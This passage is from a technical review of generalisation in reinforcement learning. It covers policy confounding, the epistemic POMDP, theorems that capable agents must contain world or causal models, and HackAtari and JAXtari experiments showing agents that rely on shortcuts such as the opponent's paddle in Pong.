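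Because the same network chooses the action with and without the key, an excessive push to the right in the common case, when the agent has the key, can also make it more likely to move right in the rare case when it doesn't. Q-values don't directly correct this mistake, because Q is 0 when the agent moves right without the key, so the adjustment is also 0. The advantage for that move is between −0.695 and −0.994, which strongly discourages it.

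Suau trained agents on Key2Door, Frozen T-Maze and Diversion with PPO and with a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE. Agents trained on advantages did well both in training and in the altered tests, while those trained on Q-values did badly in the tests. In the T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages kept using the signal throughout the maze and kept taking a variety of routes.

The PPO agents that failed on ice in the earlier experiments also used advantages. Suau attributes their failure to the way most versions of PPO rescale the advantages within each batch to a standard size, which removes the effect of the factor 1 − P. When the new experiments included this rescaling, the agents again did badly in the tests. Larger batches should help agents trained on Q-values, since a larger sample's average is usually closer to the true one. They helped in Key2Door and Diversion but made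 little difference in the T-Maze.

Suau acknowledges that the theorem has limits. It assumes that Q reflects the returns that followed from the full state, even though V depends only on the representation. If a network estimates Q from the same reduced representation, the formula no longer holds. No weighting can help with an event that never occurs in the batch. The method probably works mostly by slowing the agent's commitment to a single route, so that the agent keeps what it learned while exploring. All three test environments are tiny and were designed to expose policy confounding, so we can learn little from the experiments about how much the choice between Q-values and advantages matters in larger systems.

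### Wider experience

Another remedy is to keep training on routes that the agent has abandoned. DQN does this by storing past experience in a *replay buffer* and learning from samples of it. Suau and colleagues found that this protected agents in the T-Maze when the buffer held 100,000 steps. When it held only 10,000, the old routes dropped out and performance on ice declined.

Random actions can also break the correlation. DQN agents with the small buffer coped with the ice if they kept acting at random 10 percent of the time. PPO agents coped if random moves replaced 20 percent of their actions in training. In an earlier version of Key2Door, however, random noise wasn't enough.

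Results from simulated robots suggest that off-policy training does not always solve the problem. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, let one trained agent control a walking robot for a while, then handed control to another agent trained separately on the same task. They took the handover points only from successful runs, so the robot was in a state from which a good agent could continue. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot fell or otherwise failed, for PPO and SAC, an off-policy method.

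| Robot | PPO, continuing its own run | PPO, taking over from another PPO agent | SAC, continuing its own run | SAC, taking over from another SAC agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9 | 81.6 | 0.9 | 38.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.0 | 70.1 | 0.8 | 26.9 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 56.5 | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Ant | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

SAC agents did better than PPO agents, but they still failed far more often than usual on three of the robots. Ant was the exception, probably because its four legs make it hard to knock over. Lan and colleagues noticed that each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in its own particular posture, which it had to restore after a handover.

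Suau and colleagues interpret these failures as a simple form of policy confounding. The experiment shows poor out-of-trajectory generalisation, but it doesn't show that the agents had learned a false cue. They may never have practised recovering from another agent's posture. When Lan and colleagues restarted some SAC training runs from states the agent had visited earlier, failure rates fell by more than a factor of three in most settings, which either explanation would predict.

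Wider experience in familiar environments can also help in new ones. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, built a cross-shaped world in which the agent has to reach the centre. Each of the four training versions had its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that always goes straight to the centre sees each colour with only one correct action, so colour predicts the action perfectly. If it also visits the other arms, it sees every colour with every action and the correlation disappears. A standard PPO agent learned all four versions but failed on a white background. An agent trained from all the arms also handled white, although its extra training never included that colour.

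More exploration is not always better, though. Agents often estimate a state's value from their estimates for the states that follow it. An exploring agent takes many odd actions and rarely finds out what would have happened if it had behaved sensibly afterwards, so its estimates can be wrong. A network may have to learn new accidental patterns to fit them.

Weltevrede and colleagues therefore let an agent explore for a random number of steps at the start of each episode, then trained it only on its attempt to solve the task from wherever it ended up. In a world of four connected rooms, this agent did better on new layouts than one that explored continuously, even though continuous exploration covered more of the training layouts. The first agent's value estimates were also more accurate, though the experiment doesn't prove that this accuracy caused the improvement.

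### When there are too few environments

An agent may use the right cue and still generalise badly. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can follow a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 percent of the time. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map correctly, so following the map earns more reward. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

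The map shows where the otters are, so it isn't a spurious cue. The task is technically *fully observed*, because the map contains the information the robot needs. But the robot has trained on too few maps to read all of them correctly, so the otters' location is partly hidden from it.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a general result. Let D be what the agent has learned about its training environments, and let P(M | D) be the probability that M is the true environment given D. Now imagine a game that begins each episode by drawing an M from this distribution, without revealing which one it drew. They call this game the *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't see the whole state, and "epistemic" indicates that the agent's own ignorance is what hides it. If J is the expected return of policy π, then

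J(π in the game) = E[J(π in M) | D]

The right-hand side is the policy's expected return at test time, if the agent's initial assumptions about possible environments were sound. The policy that will do best in a new environment is therefore the one that does best in a game where M is hidden. Such a policy usually needs memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about which M the agent is in. Ordinary training optimises the policy for the training environments, where the agent may have no uncertainty about M left to resolve.

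In their experiment, an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets the answer right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A DQN agent learned to give one fixed answer for each picture, so when it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer. Agents that changed their answer after a mistake did better on new pictures and no worse in training, where mistakes no longer happened.

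Suppose an agent must keep guessing what a new picture shows until it is right, and the picture has an 80 percent chance of being a shirt and a 20 percent chance of being a coat. An agent that always answers "shirt" will never be right if the picture is a coat. An agent that remembers its first guess can switch to "coat" if "shirt" was wrong, so it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent without memory does best to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which means answering "shirt" two-thirds of the time and making 0.8 wrong guesses on average. The three policies are equally good on any picture the agent can identify with certainty.

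The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, so adding the same amount everywhere isn't a reliable substitute. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained four policies on overlapping samples of levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them. After training on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games, this method beat PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started from. The combined policies avoided this decline.

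### Models of the usual route

Some agents plan ahead with a world model, and that model may also be accurate only for familiar behaviour. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of model. A full model predicts what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions. A *support-restricted* model makes predictions only for sequences that can occur when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment, and returns a failure symbol for all others.

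In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The agent can reset the bit, which makes it 0 or 1 with equal probability, or hold it as it is. After each action, a sensor reports the bit, sometimes wrongly. If the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, one reading of 1 after a reset makes it 90 percent likely that the bit is 1. A second reading of 1 after a hold raises this to 98.8 percent, and a third to 99.9 percent. The agent could go on holding forever, and each new level of confidence leads to a slightly different prediction about the next reading, so the full model needs infinitely many states.

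Now suppose the agent follows a fixed routine. It resets, holds once, holds a second time only if the sensor then reads 1, and starts again. It can only ever be in five distinguishable situations:

- about to reset
- about to hold for the first time, with either 90 or 10 percent confidence that the bit is 1
- about to hold for the second time, with either 98.8 or 50 percent confidence

The restricted model needs these five states and one more for failure. Baltieri and colleagues prove that a restricted model never needs more than one state beyond those required to predict the agent's ordinary interaction with its environment.

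When a trained network has to predict the result of an unfamiliar sequence of actions, it produces an answer rather than a failure symbol. MuZero is a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, and compared the rewards the model predicted with the true rewards for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

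MuZero normally avoids much of this error because its policy steers search towards familiar actions. When He and colleagues removed that guidance and relied on the model alone to evaluate outcomes, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It still partly worked in Cart Pole, so the model had learned something that carried over to less familiar actions.

The full model is easier to learn than the contrast between six states and infinitely many suggests. In the hidden-bit example, one short rule covers every case: set the odds to even after a reset, then multiply them by 9 for each reading of 1 and divide them by 9 for each reading of 0. An agent that had learned this rule could make correct predictions after 20 holds as easily as after two. As long as it kept to the routine, it would receive exactly as much reward as an agent that knew only the five situations. The routine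 therefore neither forces an agent to learn the fuller representation nor prevents it from doing so. This is why theorems that competence requires a world model have to assume competence at more than a single routine.

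## Theory: what an agent must know to succeed when things change

An agent that follows one routine needs to know only the facts that matter to that routine. A more versatile agent presumably needs to know more, and attempts to prove this go back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the 1970 paper's theorem is much weaker than its title suggests, because a trivial controller can satisfy it. Richens and Everitt instead assume that an agent succeeds under many different changes, and work out what it must have learned.

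### Many changes to one environment

They consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as which lever to pull, and earns a reward that depends on the decision and on the environment. A causal model of the environment consists of a diagram of which variables directly affect which, together with the probability of each variable's value given its direct causes. Their main theorem has five premises:

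- The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, or random mixtures of these. Forcing a lamp on is a local intervention, and so is reversing its state.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, but gets no practice in the changed environment.
- Under every such change, to any variable, the agent's regret is at most δ.
- The agent's decision affects its reward directly, and not by altering the environment.
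- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment. If the left lever always paid, an agent could succeed without knowing anything else.

Richens and Everitt prove that the decisions of such an agent determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect its reward. The model is exact if δ is 0. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links. The theorem has exceptions only in finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the reward varies without changing its average.

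The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the left lever is live in 80 percent of rooms, and the lamp is on exactly when the left lever is live. An experimenter covers the lamp and tells the agent that an electrician will make the right lever live with probability q and otherwise leave the room alone. The left lever is then live with probability (1 − q) × 0.8, so an optimal agent pulls it until q reaches 0.375, where that probability is 1/2. An experimenter who didn't know the 80 percent figure, p, could calculate it from the q at which the agent switches by solving (1 − 0.375) × p = 1/2, which gives p = 0.8.

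The agent's decisions also show which way causation runs. If the lamp is off and nobody has interfered, the agent should pull the right lever. If someone has forced the lamp off, the left lever is still live 80 percent of the time, so the agent should pull the left one. Pulling the left lever in that case would be a mistake if the lamp controlled the levers. An agent that reliably gets both cases right has therefore distinguished between the two causal diagrams.

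Letting the agent know what has changed makes the conclusion more general. The theorem also covers an agent that copes without this information, because that agent could cope with it too, by ignoring it. The premise about the decision is more restrictive, because it excludes mazes and most other reinforcement learning tasks, where actions affect what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such tasks. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, credit Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending it to sequential decisions in 2025.

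### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy is deterministic and depends on the goal and what has happened so far.

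A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

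P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds)

Here δ is the allowed shortfall, as a proportion of the best possible success rate. If the best policy would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

Now let p be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ of this probability, with

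|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.153 for goals of depth 21 and at most 0.048 for goals of depth 201. Longer goals can make up for a low success rate. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but if it does so on goals of depth 1,801, the bound is again 0.048.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If p is 0.01, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 201, the error can be as large as p, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event.

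The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach at the very next step, and prove that its choices put no limits on p. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. An observer who sees only its choices can't rule out a world where all the actions have the same effects, and there p could be anything from 0 to 1.

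An agent also needs to know less to cope with new goals than to cope with changes to the environment. Suppose the lamp and the live lever always change together. An agent can plan for any goal in that building if it knows how its actions affect the pair, even if it doesn't know which one controls the other. It needs to know that only if someone may interfere with one of them.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

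The proof of the general-agents theorem includes a procedure for extracting p. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability p = 0.7 each time a robot pushes it, and an experimenter wants to find p by watching the robot. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways, each involving ten pushes. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times. The arm it raises shows which alternative it is pursuing.

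| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Arm an optimal robot raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | right |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | right |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | left |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | left |

The experimenter increases k from 0 and notes where the robot first raises its left arm. Here that happens at 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7 when divided by the 10 pushes. The estimate matches the true probability exactly partly by luck, because any true probability between about 0.645 and 0.741 would make the robot switch at 7. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 70, which narrows the range to about 0.694 to 0.704. The experimenter never has to see the door pushed, because the robot's first movement is enough to make the estimate.

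An imperfect robot may switch arms at the wrong value of k. If δ is 0.4, the robot can still raise its right arm at k = 7, because 0.383 is more than 60 percent of 0.617. It must raise its left arm at k = 8, because the right arm would give it less than a fifth of the best chance. The estimate is therefore either 0.7 or 0.8.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With a maximum goal depth of 100, the average error was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.032 for agents trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's premise. The procedure still recovered most of the probabilities fairly well.

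These agents were designed to plan with a learned model. The experiment therefore confirms that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone, but it is not evidence that an agent without a built-in model would have learned one.

### Agents that randomise or see only part of the world

Many reinforcement learning agents choose some of their actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents if δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices carry no information about the door.

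The guarantee is also weaker when the agent randomises. For 100 pushes, a true probability of 0.7 and a δ of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing at all. This is possible because the goals concern what actually happens rather than what the agent observes, and they have no time limit. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, perhaps without noticing. Only its first movement requires knowledge, because that is when it must commit to the more likely alternative. Cifuentes concedes that if the goals concerned only what the robot could observe, a blind robot could be optimal while knowing nothing about the door.

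In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) avoids this oddity by asking agents to bet on their own future observations. An agent succeeds if it correctly predicts whether some event will follow a fixed sequence of actions. Nayebi also requires only low average regret across the bets, which is more realistic than a guarantee for every goal.

The betting argument explains why an agent needs memory. Suppose two histories lead to the same current observation, but an event is 90 percent likely after one and 10 percent likely after the other. An agent that remembers which history occurred can succeed 90 percent of the time in both cases. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories bets the same way in both cases and averages 50 percent. Its regret, as a proportion of the best possible success rate, is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. Any agent with lower regret on these bets must remember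 something that distinguishes the two histories.

To bet correctly at even odds, an agent needs to know only whether the event is more likely than not, so its bets don't reveal the exact probability. Nayebi proves that the same bets can be correct in two different worlds. Varying the odds solves this problem, as varying k does for the door.

### Agents that do not know which environment they are in

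Richens and Everitt assume the agent knows what has changed, but in practice an agent usually has to find out. Yamin and colleagues therefore ask what an agent must remember when it could be in any of several environments and can tell them apart only from its own experience.

Two environments may differ in ways that don't matter to the agent, so Yamin and colleagues concentrate on pairs that call for different actions at the same place. They assume that any good policy reaches this place in both environments with probability at least ρ, and does so by step T. They also assume that the good actions there in one environment are all bad in the other, and that a bad action lowers the agent's expected return from that point by at least a fixed amount, the *value gap*. An agent whose return is close enough to the best in every environment must then have different memories, on average, when it reaches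 that place in the two environments. "Close enough" means that its shortfall is less than

½ × ρ × γᵀ × value gap

where γ is the discount factor. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the environments, it behaves the same way in both, so it must choose badly at least half the time in one of them. Each bad choice costs at least the value gap. The other two factors allow for the chance that the agent never gets there and for the discounting of later rewards.

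Suppose ρ is 0.9, T is 20, γ is 0.99 and the value gap is 0.5. Since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.818, the threshold is

½ × 0.9 × 0.818 × 0.5 ≈ 0.184

An agent that always comes within 0.184 of the best return must therefore remember something about which environment it is in. The closer it comes, the more its memory must differ between the two environments. If it falls short by only 0.05, someone who inspected its memory at that place could identify the environment at least 86 percent of the time, assuming the two were equally likely.

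Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, in which a corridor leads to a fork and the agent must take the upper or lower arm. In one version the controls for up and down are swapped, and the agent doesn't know which version it is in. After training, an agent without memory succeeded in 19 percent of episodes, less than the 50 percent it could have got by always pressing the same control. Agents with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 percent.

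Yamin and colleagues then tried to identify the version from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first arrival, they did no better than chance for any agent. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, they identified the version at least 97 percent of the time for agents with memory and half the time for agents without it.

The chance result on first arrival follows from the design, because nothing in the corridor reveals the controls. For the same reason, no agent could have met the theorem's threshold at that moment. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each environment, and that policy doesn't need time to find out which environment it is in. The theorem therefore applies only when the agent can gather enough evidence before the choice that matters.

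An agent can remember which environment it is in without having a model of that environment. In ForkWorld, the agent only has to remember whether the controls are swapped. Yamin and colleagues prove that the local effects of the agent's actions can be recovered from its memory, but only under the stronger assumption that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of each action for a rich set of additional goals.

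### Does reward produce the competence?

All these theorems assume a competent agent and prove what it must know. As Richens and Everitt acknowledge, none of them shows that training by reward produces such an agent. Training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but if several causal models fit the training data, the agent can't determine from the data which one is right, as with the lamp and the cable in the lever rooms.

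The theorems imply that a reward-trained agent that copes with every local intervention can't have learned only correlations. If an agent lacks a causal fact that bears on its reward, it must do badly under at least one intervention, so sufficiently thorough testing would reveal the gap.

No one can test every intervention on every variable in a realistic environment, so an agent that passes a hundred tests may be relying on a good model or on shortcuts that happen to work in those tests.

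### Is the recovered model one that the agent uses?

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem establishes only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, not that the agent plans with one. In the sticky door example, a robot could look up k in a stored list and raise its right arm for values from 0 to 6 and its left arm from 7 upwards. The experimenter would recover 0.7 from this robot as easily as from one that calculated the chances, but the list contains no probability and wouldn't help the robot decide whether to use the door or a window.

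One reply is that no agent could store such a list for every goal, because the number of possible goals of a given depth is, as Cifuentes notes, astronomically large. An agent that handles them all probably has to work out its answers from something more compact. This is a good reason to expect a usable model in a general agent, but it is not part of the proof, which requires success on only a small set of goals for each probability. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a list with ten entries for each would have only 20,000 entries.

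The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. Richens and colleagues describe an agent that has learned an accurate model but makes mistakes when planning with it, so its choices would be a poor guide to what it knows. To find out whether a network contains a model and acts on it, researchers have to examine and alter the network's internal activity.

### Narrow agents

Real agents are usually good at some things and bad at others, and the general-agents theorem gives no useful guarantee about an agent that fails even one of the goals the theorem relies on. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is unavoidable for any imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone. For every δ below 1, such an agent does worse than δ permits on some goal, though that goal may be very deep.

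Lu and colleagues therefore apply the argument to one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on the chance that a key turns in a lock, an observer can accurately infer that chance from its choices, however little the agent knows about the rest of the building. They trained an agent on a limited number of random walks in a maze with 625 cells and identified the transitions on which it met their standard. When they put a key and a door at such transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions on which it had not met the standard, it often got stuck in loops. This agent, too, was built to plan with a model. The check also requires the examiner to know the true probabilities already, so it can audit an agent only in a known environment.

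Nayebi similarly concludes that an agent has to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. The theorems are therefore compatible with policy confounding, in which an agent's own habits make a relevant fact redundant. The agent in Suau's Key2Door corridor trained with one goal and one starting point, and the theorems require nothing of such an agent.

The theorems would set requirements for an agent that also had to succeed when it started beside the door without the key. An agent that relies on location alone can't do this. Experiments on policy confounding measure what an agent retains when its rewarded behaviour takes it through a few familiar situations, whereas the theorems concern agents that already succeed across many situations, including ones their habits would never lead them into.

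## Experiments with altered and unseen video games

Researchers have mostly used video games to find out whether reward-trained agents cope with many changes. They either test an agent on levels it has never played or alter the game it trained on.

### Memorised mazes and unseen levels

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly generated mazes. The agents could memorise a large number of mazes and still fail on new ones. Two standard precautions often made no difference: *sticky actions*, which sometimes make the game repeat the agent's last move instead of its new one, and *random starts*, which vary the beginning of each episode. Both disrupt an agent that repeats a fixed sequence of moves, but they have little effect on one that has memorised the right move for every square of a familiar maze, because it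 can continue from any square.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used CoinRun, a video game they built, to find out how many levels an agent needs before it stops memorising them. They trained PPO agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played levels it had never seen.

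Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, which is usually called overfitting. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000 levels. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels did best on new ones.

That agent played about 2 million levels, nearly all of them only once. If the other agents played about as many episodes, the agent with 100 levels played each one 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels played each one 125 times. Even 125 attempts were apparently enough for an agent to learn something true only of that level.

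Cobbe and colleagues also made a harder version, in which the coins are scattered over platforms and the agent has to explore to collect them all. Agents again overfitted when trained on up to about 4,000 levels. Past a certain point, however, their scores on the training levels rose as the number of levels grew, even though a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the easy levels in a large set teach skills that the agent then uses on the hard ones. If so, the agents had learned something reusable, because memorising some levels would not have helped them on others.

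In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the method to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

These curves show how much variety it takes to make memorising levels a poor strategy, but they can't reveal a shortcut that works on every level, such as running right in CoinRun and ignoring the coin.

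### The same levels, a different network

An agent's design and training also affect what it learns from a given set of levels. Cobbe and colleagues compared a simple three-layer convolutional network with a deeper one from IMPALA, a reinforcement learning system that trains across many machines. The deeper network did better on new levels at every training set size. A larger version did better still, although further increases in size brought diminishing returns.

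Cobbe and colleagues then trained agents on 500 levels and tried to reduce overfitting by penalising large weights in the network, switching off random units during training, and covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles. All three helped, but making the agent act more randomly in training helped more, whether the experimenters overrode some of its moves or rewarded it for keeping its choices varied. This fits with the policy-confounding experiments, where random moves kept agents from settling on one route and forgetting the facts they needed elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and they expect randomness to help less in games that are already unpredictable.

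### Editing Atari games while they run

HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games by Blüml and colleagues, changes a game's rules, objects or appearance, whereas new levels keep the rules the same. The games' source code isn't public, so the software edits values in the console's memory as the game runs. By 2025 the collection held more than 224 variations of over 33 games, most meant to be no harder than the original.

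In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. One variation removes the monkeys and coconuts. In Frostbite, the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, and one variation lines the blocks up and holds them still. The smallest change moves the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, and players often fail to notice it.

Blüml and colleagues tested ten kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games. Six kinds learned directly from the screen: DQN, three of its descendants (M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. The other four received some information about objects:

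- Two saw the screen with everything except the objects masked out, a method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), which had made agents more robust to visual changes.
- One was a neural network that received the objects' properties in place of the picture.
- The last, called SCoBots, made its decisions from concepts that people can read and check.

Most of the agents trained for 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed. Some of the agents with masked screens trained for only 40 million. None of the agents trained on the variations.

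### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest case is Pong, a simple table tennis game in which each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent follows a fixed rule, moving its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and an agent can learn to place its own paddle by watching the opponent's.

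In a variation called LazyEnemy, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This doesn't affect the ball, so a player who watches the ball should do at least as well as before, but an agent that relies on the paddle to track the ball loses its cue. In Pearl's terms, observing the paddle's height in the ordinary game gives a lot of information about the ball, while setting the height from outside gives none.

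A match ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The last two columns measure each score from −21, the worst possible.

| Player | Original | Lazy opponent | Original, from the worst score | Lazy opponent, from the worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 39 | 6 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 30 | 27 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | 5.8 | 8.8 |

In Pong, PPO lost 33 of its 39 points when the opponent became lazier. IMPALA lost 3 of its 30, so Pong does not force an agent to depend on the opponent's paddle. The object-based agents' scores ranged from 17 to −20. An agent given a clean list of objects can still rely on the wrong one, because the list includes the opponent's paddle.

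People improved slightly, but they were poor players to begin with. Even after its performance collapsed, the PPO agent played about as well as people had in the original game. The comparison therefore shows how a change to the game affects each player, but is little evidence of which plays Pong better.

To find out what a network relies on, researchers often use *importance maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect its output. *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a web page by the TU Darmstadt research group about this work, describes the Pong agents' maps as intuitive. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, where a sensible player would look. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle affected the agent's choices, but they couldn't show that the agent was using it to locate the ball.

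Hiding the opponent also made agents play worse, as we would expect if they were using its paddle as a cue. But both changes make the screen unfamiliar, which could also explain the worse play. A more decisive test would put the opponent's paddle at various wrong heights and check whether the agent's paddle followed it.

### Results across the games

Blüml and colleagues combined results from games with different scoring systems by using a scale on which random play scores 0 and an expert human player scores 1. In their summary of the results, the average score fell by 1.0 to 1.4 for PPO, DQN and DQN's descendants, by 0.6 or 0.7 for three of the object-based agents, by 0.5 for IMPALA, and by 0.2 for SCoBots. An agent with a lower starting score has less room to fall, so the size of the drop doesn't measure robustness alone.

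IMPALA has become the main counterexample to a pessimistic reading of these results. It lost more than half of its performance in 10 of 15 games, but its average on the altered games was still above expert level because it was so good at the original ones. For example, an agent that performs three times as well as an expert and loses 60 percent of its performance still performs 1.2 times as well as the expert.

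Much of what IMPALA learned must therefore have carried over to the altered games, though much of its advantage depended on details that the variations removed. Blüml and colleagues emphasise this dependence, but someone choosing an agent for a task might reasonably care more about what carried over.

The deeper IMPALA network also did better on new CoinRun levels. In the Atari tests, PPO and the DQN family used the simpler network, and the choice of algorithm mattered less than the choice of network or the use of objects. The CoinRun comparison isolates the effect of the network because both networks were trained with PPO, whereas in the Atari tests IMPALA also differed from the others in its algorithm.

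### People on the same variations

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played its variation for 15 minutes. The paper reports that 160 people finished, and gives the number of participants as 128 after exclusions in one place and 134 in another, which is only about nine people per game in either case.

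In most of the games, people did at least as well on the variation as on the original. They did slightly worse on the Bank Heist variation and worse on the Ms Pac-Man variation, which uses a different maze. Because people also found the new maze harder, an agent's failure there is weak evidence that the agent learned a shortcut.

The order of play probably makes people look better at handling the variation than they are. They always played it last, after nearly half an hour of play, when they were likely still improving, whereas the agents had finished training and could no longer learn. If the variation lowered people's scores but practice raised them by the same amount, the scores would stay level. A second group that played only the original game would have shown how much people gained from practice alone.

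Practice can't easily explain the whole difference. Crossing a road with no moving cars takes little practice, yet agents with 39 days of experience still got worse at it.

### One game, and no other knowledge

A more serious objection is that each agent was trained on only one game, while people arrive with years of experience of roads, ladders and bouncing balls. When a person crosses the road of stationary cars in Freeway, we can't tell how much of that ability came from 15 minutes of play and how much from a lifetime of crossing streets. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Human-level but not human-like*, also found that deep reinforcement learning agents don't use what they see in a game the way people do.

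The comparison with people therefore doesn't show that learning from reward is inferior to whatever people do. A fairer comparison would use agents that had already played many games, or test both people and agents on a game in which ordinary knowledge is useless.

The objection does not change the findings about the agents themselves. The PPO agent had 200 million frames in which to learn that the ball matters in Pong, but it came to depend on something else. Narrow experience cannot fully explain this, because PPO and IMPALA both trained only on Pong and performed very differently when the opponent became lazy.

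### Rebuilt games and relative positions

Several of the same researchers have since repeated the test. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that anyone can edit the rules directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on altered versions. The agents did worse on most of the alterations, including those that simplified the game. In several games, they did worse even when only the pictures of the objects were swapped and the rules stayed the same.

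Delfosse and colleagues also remark that an agent trained on the original version of a game can't simply play a faithful remake, because small differences in the code or the random numbers are enough to spoil its policy. They didn't measure this effect, but it would be a striking sign that the agent depends on small details, since a person who has learned Pong on one machine can play it on another.

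Some alterations to a game are not fair tests of generalisation because they change which policy is best. For example, turning a bonus into a penalty can do this.

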